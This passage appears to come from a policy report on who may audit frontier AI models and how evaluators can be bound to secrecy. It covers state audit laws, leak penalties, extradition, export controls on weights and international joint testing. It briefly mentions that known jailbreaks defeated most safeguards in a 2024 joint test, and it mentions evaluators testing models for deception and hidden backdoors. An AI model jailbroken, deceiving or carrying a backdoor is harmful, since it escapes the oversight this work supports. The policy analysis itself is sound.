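The agency may be able to fix some of this by adopting further standards of "professional conduct" for registered auditors, since a rule against leaking would fit those words. The penalty would be removal from the registry, not prison, and it would fall on the registered business, which is often a firm. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from these additional rules, but their own code forbids them to disclose a client's confidential information without consent. An accountant who leaks a training method could therefore already lose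 her licence, a penalty that doesn't exist for machine learning researchers because they are not licensed.

The omission matters more because registered auditors must keep the documents that support their findings for at least ten years, while Illinois lets a developer forbid an auditor to keep anything. Anyone trying to satisfy both states with a single audit would face conflicting demands. An auditor that kept ten years of files on several developers' safeguards would also be an attractive target for thieves. The agency could let auditors meet the duty by leaving sensitive files under seal in a secure archive on the developer's premises.

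### California's designated IVOs

The second law adds a higher status. According to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, it takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary framework. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish its criteria, application requirements and procedures for suspending an IVO by 1 January 2028. The law sets no deadline for the first designation.

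IVO status comes closer to accreditation than the registry does. An applicant must set out its qualifications, benchmarks and methods, with documents that let the agency check them. The agency must consider the applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, called IVOs "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. Neither of the two California laws provides for a licence, and an auditor can do covered audits without becoming an IVO, although *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the laws as a licensing process.

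SB 813 imposes no express duty of secrecy either. The agency's suspension procedures must take account of "lapses in cybersecurity" and of conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity. A leak could easily count as either, so an IVO has more to lose from a leak than an ordinary registered auditor does. But the law gives an IVO no right to see anything, and no developer has to hire an IVO.

The bill's first versions would have given developers a stronger reason to volunteer. One would have given a company a defence against injury claims if an approved body had certified its model. The next would have had courts presume that such a company took reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is only relevant evidence. This is fairer to people harmed by a model, but developers have little to gain from letting an IVO look closely.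 A company may still want the evidence, or its insurers and customers may ask for it.

### A study in Virginia and a Senate provision in Massachusetts

Virginia considered licensing IVOs but decided to study the idea first. An early text, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), would have had the state's IT agency issue the licenses. Each applicant would have proposed its own definition of acceptable risk, with measurements and targets for meeting it, and the agency would have approved or rejected the plan. The bill would not have required developers to seek verification.

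Under the Virginia bill, an IVO would have lost its licence if a model it had verified caused material harm of the kind it was licensed to prevent, unless the agency thought that allowing a chance to fix the problem was in the public interest. The bill lacked the FRONTIER Act's exception for an IVO that had already reported the problem, so IVOs would have had good reason to accept only the safest clients. It allowed IVOs to redact trade secrets from their annual reports but created no duty to keep them secret.

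The legislature replaced all this with a single paragraph. The governor approved it on 8 April, and it took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires the commission to consider whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) is feasible, what it would cost, and whether the risks can be measured. If the commission recommends a framework, it must also consider licensing and which agency could run it. Its report was due on 1 November 2026. In late October, the Transparency Coalition expected legislators to take up a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study worked as intended.

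The Massachusetts Senate voted to require independent evaluation without waiting for a study. Its provision went to a conference committee, where negotiators from the two chambers agree on a common text and can drop anything that only one chamber passed. If the provision does not become law before the two-year session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. The negotiators' most important decision would be who counts as independent. If they let the developer decide, Massachusetts would repeat the main weakness of the Illinois law. They could easily avoid this by accepting evaluators that another state or a federal agency had approved.

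### The state schemes compared

| State | Form of status | Who decides whether an evaluator qualifies? | What access follows? | When does it start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Private qualification | The developer, under criteria in the Act | Materials reasonably necessary for a compliance audit | 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Registration | Nobody in advance, though the agency can remove an auditor | None | 2029 |
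| California, SB 813 | Designation as an IVO | The Government Operations Agency | None | After the criteria, due by 2028 |
| Virginia | Prospective licensing | Perhaps a state agency | None yet | Not before new legislation |
| Massachusetts | Mandated testing | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Only if it becomes law |

Illinois gives auditors a right of access but no official status, while California does the reverse. The obvious improvement is to combine the two. Illinois could accept only auditors that California has designated as IVOs, so it would not need to build its own agency. California could require large developers to hire an IVO, and the cost to developers would be modest if one report served both states. SB 813 already requires California's agency to avoid duplicating other audits where practicable.

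According to CalMatters, Anthropic, Fathom and the audit firm A-LIGN supported AB 1405, while the state's Chamber of Commerce, several technology trade groups and the California Board of Accountancy opposed it. The Business Software Alliance, one of those trade groups, objected that California was designing a general framework for auditors before deciding which problems need audits. The objection has some merit, because a registry that covers both hiring software and frontier models provides little evidence of an auditor's competence in either. But evaluators take years to train, and they are unlikely to invest in the work if all the rules about who may do it come after the audits are due.

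### Whether there are enough evaluators

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines how California should carry out its 2025 frontier law. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while public bodies check the results. It concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. According to the report, the state's first choices will shape its approach for years. If so, the two years before the registry opens are the time to decide who is competent to audit and what confidentiality auditors owe.

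Staffing the Illinois audits alone seems possible. If eight developers qualify and each audit takes six specialists four months, as in Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, the audits would take 16 person-years each year and require 48 people if they all ran at once. The field probably has a few hundred people with the right skills. Accountants could also do much of a compliance audit, leaving the specialists to judge the technical evidence.

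But the same specialists are in demand elsewhere. If each of those eight companies also kept six evaluators embedded all year, the total would rise to 64 person-years, before counting the EU's evaluations or the government institutes' own staff. Conflict-of-interest rules then remove some of the best-qualified people. Later moves by three contributors to Carnegie's report illustrate how small the field is: one has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has gone to the California Office of Emergency Services. AB 1405 sensibly bars an individual from an audit only if she had a material role in its subject matter at that company within the previous 12 months.

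Evaluators may be limited more by computing than by staff. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website. METR did its analysis with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Eight such investigations a year would cost $3.2 million in credits. METR could afford that from the money it has raised, but most nonprofits and university groups could not. An evaluator that relies on free credits also has little leverage if the developer decides the evaluator has seen enough. Illinois allows developers to pay auditors, so the credits would probably not count as a forbidden financial interest. But a state could do better by having developers pay into a fund that buys computing for evaluators.

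California's registration fee could shrink the pool further. The Government Operations Agency expects AB 1405 to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, and the fees may cover the reasonable costs of running it. If auditors paid the full amount, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year with 50 registered, or $10,000 to $20,000 with 500. The larger number is possible because the registry covers audits of every kind of AI, and the legislature could also pay part of the cost from general taxation. The agency should still charge small nonprofits less, or the registry will favour the large accounting firms, the evaluators least likely to have tested a model for deception.

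### Whether a state could create sworn status

States can define their own crimes, and they already punish some breaches of official secrecy. California, for example, makes it a misdemeanour for state tax staff to disclose the contents of a tax return without authority. It also treats stealing a trade secret as theft, but only if a prosecutor proves that the defendant meant to deprive the owner of control over the secret or to appropriate it. California could amend AB 1405 to require each individual auditor to sign a declaration, and to make it an offence for the auditor to knowingly disclose weights, training methods or hazardous details without permission, whatever the motive.

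Federal law leaves room for such an offence, because the Economic Espionage Act generally does not displace state civil or criminal remedies for trade secret theft. But the Act's immunity for confidential reports to officials also limits state trade secret law. Congress could still override a state scheme, although the FRONTIER Act as drafted would probably stop states from burdening developers but not from punishing evaluators who leak.

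The First Amendment also limits whom a state can punish for a leak. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), the Supreme Court overturned a newspaper's conviction for accurately reporting a confidential inquiry into a judge. The Court did not decide whether Virginia could have punished a participant in the inquiry for telling the newspaper. A state could probably punish a sworn evaluator who leaked confidential information, because she had agreed to keep it secret in exchange for access, but probably not a journalist who lawfully received and published it. The state's case against the evaluator would be strong if she leaked model weights but weak if she warned that a model was unsafe.

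A state offence would have one advantage over a federal one, because the president can pardon only federal crimes. President Trump's pardon of Anthony Levandowski for trade secret theft, for instance, would not have covered a conviction under California law.

The main weakness of sworn status under state law is that states have more difficulty punishing an auditor for misconduct elsewhere than requiring the audit itself. States have considerable power over companies that do business with their residents. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. By the same logic, Illinois can require an audit of a developer based in San Francisco, and it could require that the auditor be sworn. But suppose an evaluator takes an oath in Illinois, steals a training method while working at the developer's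 office in California, and sells it to a buyer in Texas. Illinois could base its case only on the oath, because the theft, the sale and most of the harm happened in other states.

California is much better placed to prosecute, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. The Supreme Court held in *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911) that a state may punish someone for acts outside its borders that were meant to cause harm inside them and did. If an evaluator sworn in California copied weights from a server in Oregon to sell them, California could argue that she had harmed a company in San Francisco, provided that its legislature had written the offence to cover acts outside the state. Other states must normally hand over a suspect who fled from California, but they have more discretion over one who was not there when she committed the crime. The agency could withdraw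 her status more easily, because it can do that wherever she lives.

To extradite someone from another country, a state prosecutor has to ask the federal government to make the request, and most treaties require the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries. English law does not generally treat trade secret theft as a crime. If an evaluator in London swore an oath to California and then told a British company how a developer trains its models, she might lose her registration and face a civil suit but never face a criminal trial in California.

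## Binding foreign evaluators in joint international testing

Even an oath sworn to the federal government would be hard to enforce against an evaluator abroad. This matters most when governments test models together, because some of the testers are then from outside the developer's country. The best-documented joint tests of unreleased models are two that the United States and Britain ran in 2024. No leaks from them are known, so they provide no evidence about what would happen if someone did leak.

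### Joint tests so far

At the first AI safety summit, in November 2023, the leading developers agreed that government agencies in ten countries and the EU could test their next models before and after release, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. In April 2024 the American and British governments agreed to develop tests together, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reports. A network of government institutes, founded in 2024, ran most of the later joint exercises.

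| When | Who tested | Which model | Was it unreleased? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 2024 | US and UK | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Known jailbreaks defeated most of the safeguards tested |
| Before 5 December 2024 | US and UK | OpenAI's o1 | Yes | The two institutes ranked its hacking skills differently |
| October to November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | No | Practice in running the same tests |
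| Published February 2025 | Nine network members | Two models with public weights | No | Safeguards held up unevenly across languages |
| Published July 2025 | Nine network members | Several open and closed models | Apparently not | Lessons about how to test AI agents |

The first joint test, summarised in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, was only loosely joint. The US and UK institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" and then shared their results, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Anthropic gave both early access, but nothing in the public record suggests that either received the weights.

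The American and British institutes repeated the arrangement for o1, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes. The American institute tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges, and it solved 45 per cent, against 35 per cent for the best earlier model. The British institute used 47 challenges, some of them private. At one level of difficulty, o1 solved 36 per cent of these, against 46 per cent for the best earlier model. A government that had seen only one set of results would have misjudged how well anyone knew o1's abilities.

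The network has concentrated on this problem of method. Its current name is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In the first exercise, which NIST describes, experts from three countries met weekly to run standard benchmarks on Llama, a model anyone could download. They knew two of the benchmarks were probably too easy, but they wanted to learn how to test together.

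Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second joint testing exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether models followed safety rules in ten languages. In the third exercise, members tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cyberattack skills, and the EU's AI Office helped run the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Neither exercise's published list of participants includes the United States.

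American officials have stayed in the network. CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) says it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. But the network's exercises have mostly used public models, which needed little secrecy, so its members have hardly any shared experience of protecting another country's unreleased model.

### Which country's law bound the testers

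No published agreement seems to name the law that applied to the testers of Claude and o1. The US-UK memorandum of April 2024 provided for staff exchanges and for sharing information in line with each country's laws and contracts. Such memorandums are not normally binding and do not create criminal offenses.

Each tester probably remained under the law of her own government, so the legal consequences of a leak varied by country. An American official who leaked one of OpenAI's training methods could have gone to prison for a year under the Trade Secrets Act. A British official who leaked the same method would probably have broken her employment contract but not the Official Secrets Act, which does not protect commercial secrets. The institutes may have needed few such secrets for tests that mostly involved questions and answers, but the difference would matter more if testers had deeper access.

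The British Act has another gap, which depends on nationality. It applies abroad to British citizens and to Crown servants, including civil servants. If a Canadian on the staff of UK AISI posted instructions for making malware while visiting Toronto, she could be guilty. If she were a contractor instead, the same post would not be an offence under the Act, because she would be neither British nor a Crown servant.

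### Extradition, immunity and orders to disclose

American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. Congress extended the law on trade secret theft in 18 U.S.C. § 1837, which covers conduct abroad by US citizens and permanent residents, and by anyone else if an act "in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), an appeals court applied the section to a civil claim against a Chinese radio maker, partly because Hytera had promoted the disputed products at American trade shows. The section might not cover a foreign evaluator who never dealt with anyone in the United States.

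Congress could create an offence that applied to sworn evaluators wherever they were. Other governments might object to an American law that governed their citizens' conduct in their own countries, but the objection is weaker when those citizens have voluntarily taken an American oath in return for access.

Arresting an evaluator who is abroad is hard because extradition usually requires that the act be a serious crime in both countries. The US-UK treaty, for example, requires a possible sentence of at least a year in each. In 2008 the House of Lords ruled that Ian Norris, a British executive accused of fixing prices, could not be extradited to the United States on that charge because price-fixing alone had not been a crime in Britain at the time of the alleged conduct. Britain extradited him two years later on charges of obstructing the investigation.

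An American extradition request over leaked weights could fail in the same way, since English law has no general crime of trade secret theft. Prosecutors would probably describe the leak as fraud by abuse of position, which carries up to ten years in prison. That charge might work against an evaluator who sold the weights, but it fits less well if she published them on principle. British judges can also refuse extradition when much of the conduct took place in Britain and the interests of justice favour a trial there. They refused on this ground in 2018 for Lauri Love, who was accused of hacking American government computers, although his health was another reason.

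A tester who works for a foreign government may also have immunity. If she is an accredited diplomat, the host country can expel her but cannot prosecute her unless her government agrees. Other officials are usually immune only for official acts, which do not include selling a model for personal profit. The worst case is an official whose government ordered her to take the weights. Courts have often refused immunity to foreign spies, but she would probably be back in her own country before anyone charged her. An agreement on joint testing should therefore require each government to waive in advance any immunity for leaks.

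Another government, even a friendly one, might also order an evaluator to disclose what she knows. In November 2018 Ted Kramer, the founder of an American software company that was suing Facebook, visited London with internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. A parliamentary committee ordered him to produce them and warned that he could be fined or imprisoned if he refused. He complied, and the committee published many of them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 goes much further, requiring citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. The threat of an American penalty does little to deter an evaluator from disclosing material if her own government threatens to punish her for refusing. Governments could agree not to issue such orders about joint tests, but the only protection against a government that breaks the agreement is not to let the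 evaluator hold the material.

### A Canadian evaluator in Berlin

Suppose a Canadian citizen lives in London and works for a British nonprofit. An American developer hires the nonprofit and lets her read a model's weights on a server in Oregon. During a visit to Berlin she logs in, copies the weights and sells them to a rival company.

| Country | Its connection with the case | Could it prosecute her? |
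|---|---|---|
| United States | The developer and the server | Probably, because part of the copying took place in Oregon |
| Britain | Her home and employer | Doubtful, because it would have to rely on fraud law and show a sufficient link with Britain |
| Canada | Her citizenship | Probably not, because its trade secret offence requires deceit and it seldom punishes crimes committed wholly abroad |
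| Germany | She copied the weights there | Yes, because she acted for money |

The two countries with which she has the closest ties have the weakest cases. The United States has the strongest interest. If the police caught her in Berlin, the Americans could ask Germany to extradite her, and the request might well succeed because the sale is a crime under both countries' trade secret laws. If she reached London first, they would have to persuade a British court that the leak was fraud. If she flew to Indonesia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, they would depend on the Indonesian government's goodwill.

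Suppose instead that the developer had given the nonprofit its own copy of the weights, and she had taken it to Berlin on a laptop. She is not an American citizen or permanent resident and did nothing in the United States, so section 1837 might not cover her unless prosecutors could show that she was already planning the theft when the nonprofit obtained the file. Keeping the weights on an American server therefore makes the theft harder to commit and easier to prosecute in the United States.

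The case is also harder if she gives the weights away because she thinks everyone should have them. Her lawyer could then contest the motive that German and American trade secret law each require.

A sworn-status offence that applied to her wherever she was and regardless of her motive would give American prosecutors a much better case. But it would not require Germany to arrest her for conduct that German law did not punish. The German ceremony for binding outsiders to official secrecy would not apply either, because no German authority appointed her.

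### Deemed exports and the control of weights

A developer can get into legal trouble by showing controlled technology to a foreign evaluator, even if she leaks nothing. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to her country, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the regulation, which goes by her "most recent" citizenship or permanent residency. If a Canadian evaluator had become a permanent resident of Britain, showing her controlled technology in San Francisco would count as an export to Britain. If she held a US green card, it would normally not be a deemed export.

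Under this rule, if the technology requires a licence, the developer needs one even when the foreign evaluator has sworn an oath of secrecy and intends to keep it.

The rule applies to a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review concludes that access to weights is probably a release, but sending prompts to a model and reading its answers probably is not, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Reading activations falls in between, because an evaluator who can inspect a model's internals might learn enough about the technology for a regulator to call it a release. A careful developer would therefore get legal advice before offering white-box access to foreigners.

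As of early December 2026, no entry on the US export control list covers model weights as such. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, the Biden administration created one in January 2025, in a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the entry, 4E091, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The text of the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that the old one was never enforced.

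A developer can usually show weights to a British or Canadian evaluator without an export licence. Restrictions still apply to dealings with sanctioned people and with some military and intelligence users, and a model built for weapons could fall under other controls. The government can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.

In a letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to the Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This applied even to foreign persons working for Anthropic in the United States. Under those terms, a British government tester needed a licence just as a foreign customer did. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign persons, so it disabled both models for everyone.

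On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the export controls, but only for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

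Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. But a ruling against the order might not help evaluators who need deeper access. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that weights are the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. A court could find that a model answering a foreigner's question is not an export and still let the government stop her from seeing the weights.

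Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that the June letter had not needed review by other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026). One department could therefore halt a joint test overnight without consulting the others. Congress or the Commerce Department could prevent this by creating an exemption for approved evaluators from allied countries. Export rules already have similar exceptions for equipment and software that international nuclear and chemical inspectors need for their official work.

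### What a foreign national can be cleared to see

Foreigners cannot hold an ordinary US security clearance, but under Executive Order 12968 an agency can give them limited access to classified information for a particular project if they have special expertise it needs. They may see nothing more sensitive than the United States could release to their own government, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of their lives.

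Contractors' foreign staff can be given access to classified material under a Limited Access Authorization. It goes no higher than Secret, excludes nuclear weapons data and much intelligence material, and is available only if no suitable American can do the work. A Canadian expert on deceptive models might qualify for a specific government test, but a rule meant for rare exceptions could hardly support a standing pool of foreign evaluators.

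Testers from allied governments have an easier route, because the United States has security agreements with Britain, Canada and others under which it can accept their clearances for information it chooses to share. British testers could join a classified cyber test without separate American investigations. The agreements do not help a Canadian at a British nonprofit unless one of the governments sponsors her. They also do little to give testers access to a company's model weights, which the government cannot ordinarily classify.

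### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has sent international inspectors into private chemical plants since 1997 to check that governments are keeping their promise not to make chemical weapons. The plants' owners have formulas and processes to protect, and the inspectors come from many countries, including rivals of the country being inspected.

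The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments vet inspectors before any visit. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends each government the names, nationalities and ranks of proposed inspectors. A government has 30 days after acknowledging the list to reject anyone on it, without giving a reason. It can also object to an inspector later, and the objection takes effect after 30 days. But once it has been told of an inspection, it cannot remove an approved inspector from that team. If a government rejects so many people that the OPCW cannot do its work, the OPCW's Executive Council takes up the matter.

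A confidentiality annex sets out the inspectors' duties. Each inspector signs a secrecy agreement that lasts throughout their employment and for five years afterwards. Inspectors may request only what they need and report only facts relevant to the convention. A plant can cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go if it can still show that it is complying.

Inspectors have much the same immunity as diplomats, so that a government with something to hide cannot arrest them. After a suspected leak, the Director-General investigates and can discipline the person responsible. In a serious case, he can also waive the inspector's immunity if he thinks the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the convention's work. The waiver must be explicit.

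The convention does not make leaking a crime, so even after a waiver, a national court could try an inspector only if its own law made the conduct an offence. The OPCW therefore has the same problem as the prosecutors in the Berlin example. The annex also exempts the organisation from liability for leaks by its staff. Congress partly filled that gap in 1998 by letting companies sue the US government for inspectors' wrongs and telling the government to seek to recover the money from those responsible.

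Much of this would suit joint AI testing. Governments could avoid months of delay by approving a list of evaluators before any model was ready. A developer's government could object to individual evaluators in advance, but not after it learned what they were about to test. Few evaluators can pay for the damage from a leak, so state compensation would help, though taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should insure companies worth a trillion dollars. American law also forbids sending chemical samples abroad for analysis, and the inspections were still worthwhile. This is a close precedent for keeping model weights on the developer's premises.

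Other features would transfer badly. Chemical inspectors mainly compare a plant with its owner's declarations, and can often do so without learning how a product is made. An evaluator looking for a hidden backdoor may need to study the internals the developer most wants to protect. The inspectors' secrecy agreement ends after five years, which is probably long enough for a training method but not for instructions for making a pathogen. OPCW reports go to governments in confidence, whereas evaluators should be able to publish their findings.

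Broad immunity would be a mistake for AI evaluators from friendly countries. They need protection from a government that wants to punish them for an embarrassing report, but not from prosecution for selling model weights, and a treaty could easily make that distinction. The largest difference from chemical inspections is that no treaty gives foreign evaluators a right to see an AI model. Governments agreed to chemical inspections by treaty and then obliged companies to accept them.

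### Four ways to bind a foreign evaluator

| Design | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition of accreditation | One check of competence serves several countries | No crime for leaking and no right of access |
| Parallel offences | Makes prosecution and extradition easier | Each country has to pass a law |
| Testing only on the developer's premises | Keeps weights in one place and under one country's law | Evaluators still remember what they learned |
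| Secondment to the host government | Puts the evaluator under the host's secrecy law | Nationality rules, and less freedom to publish |

Mutual recognition would be the easiest approach to start. The American and British accreditation bodies, NVLAP and UKAS, already belong to an international arrangement whose members accept one another's accredited laboratories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the G7 meeting in Evian that an international forum should set "globally accepted standards for testing", as SecurityWeek reports. Common standards would let a laboratory accredited in Singapore or Canada offer the same test in Britain.

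Countries tend to trust each other less as testing goes deeper. More than 30 of them recognise one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls under an agreement called the Common Criteria. Since 2014 they have generally recognised only certificates at fairly basic levels of assurance, where evaluators do not examine source code. A smaller group of European governments accepts certificates at higher levels. AI testing may develop in the same way, with many countries recognising each other's black-box tests and only close allies recognising white-box ones.

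Parallel offences would help most in the Berlin case. Europe already has a model in Article 194 of the Euratom Treaty, its agreement on nuclear energy, which imposes secrecy on officials and on outsiders who learn protected information through their work with the organisation. Each member state must treat a breach as if it involved its own protected secrets, and must prosecute an offender within its jurisdiction if the Commission or another member state concerned asks it to. Under a similar agreement on AI, the Canadian could face charges in London, Toronto or Berlin, and prosecutors would not have to prove that the leak was fraud. The agreement would have to exempt warnings, since otherwise an evaluator who gave one might face prosecution in every country that had signed.

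Testing on the developer's premises needs no treaty and protects weights best. If a foreign evaluator tries to copy a file in San Francisco, guards may stop her, and American prosecutors clearly have jurisdiction. Remote login to a server in the United States keeps some of this legal advantage but offers less physical protection. Neither arrangement removes the deemed export problem or does much to protect training methods.

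Secondment works better in Britain than in the United States. The British civil service accepts Commonwealth citizens for many posts, so UK AISI could employ a Canadian, who would then be a Crown servant wherever she travelled. Americans would generally not qualify for these posts. The US civil service is mostly closed to foreigners, and the law that lets universities lend staff to federal agencies does not cover foreign governments. NIST hosts foreign guest researchers, but the Trade Secrets Act may not cover them unless Congress amends it to include them.

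Allies could sensibly combine these designs. The weights would stay with the developer, a parallel offence would deter evaluators from disclosing what they remember, and mutual recognition would spare them repeated checks. Secondment would be useful mainly for classified work, where evaluators could not publish much anyway.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, reproduced in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to support testing by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already admits evaluators under contract could comply without changing anything. The declaration does not define who is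 qualified, give evaluators a right to see unreleased models or mention a duty of secrecy.

The signers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository. This would make it easier to compare results such as the conflicting ones for o1. But nobody has decided what counts as sensitive, and the declaration sets no deadline.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement.

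CeSIA is right about enforcement, but the text contains two promises that governments could build on. The signers promise to offer confidential channels through which whistleblowers, "including employees and other relevant stakeholders", can report systemic risks without legal retaliation. Outside evaluators could easily count as stakeholders, and the promise covers more than violations of law, unlike the American immunity for trade secret reports. The signers also commit to safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", which would allow one country to accept another's standards.

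Britain and Canada could go further without waiting for the United States. If both made it a crime for an approved evaluator to leak weights, no matter who owned them, an American request to extradite the evaluator in the Berlin example would be much harder to refuse in London or Toronto.
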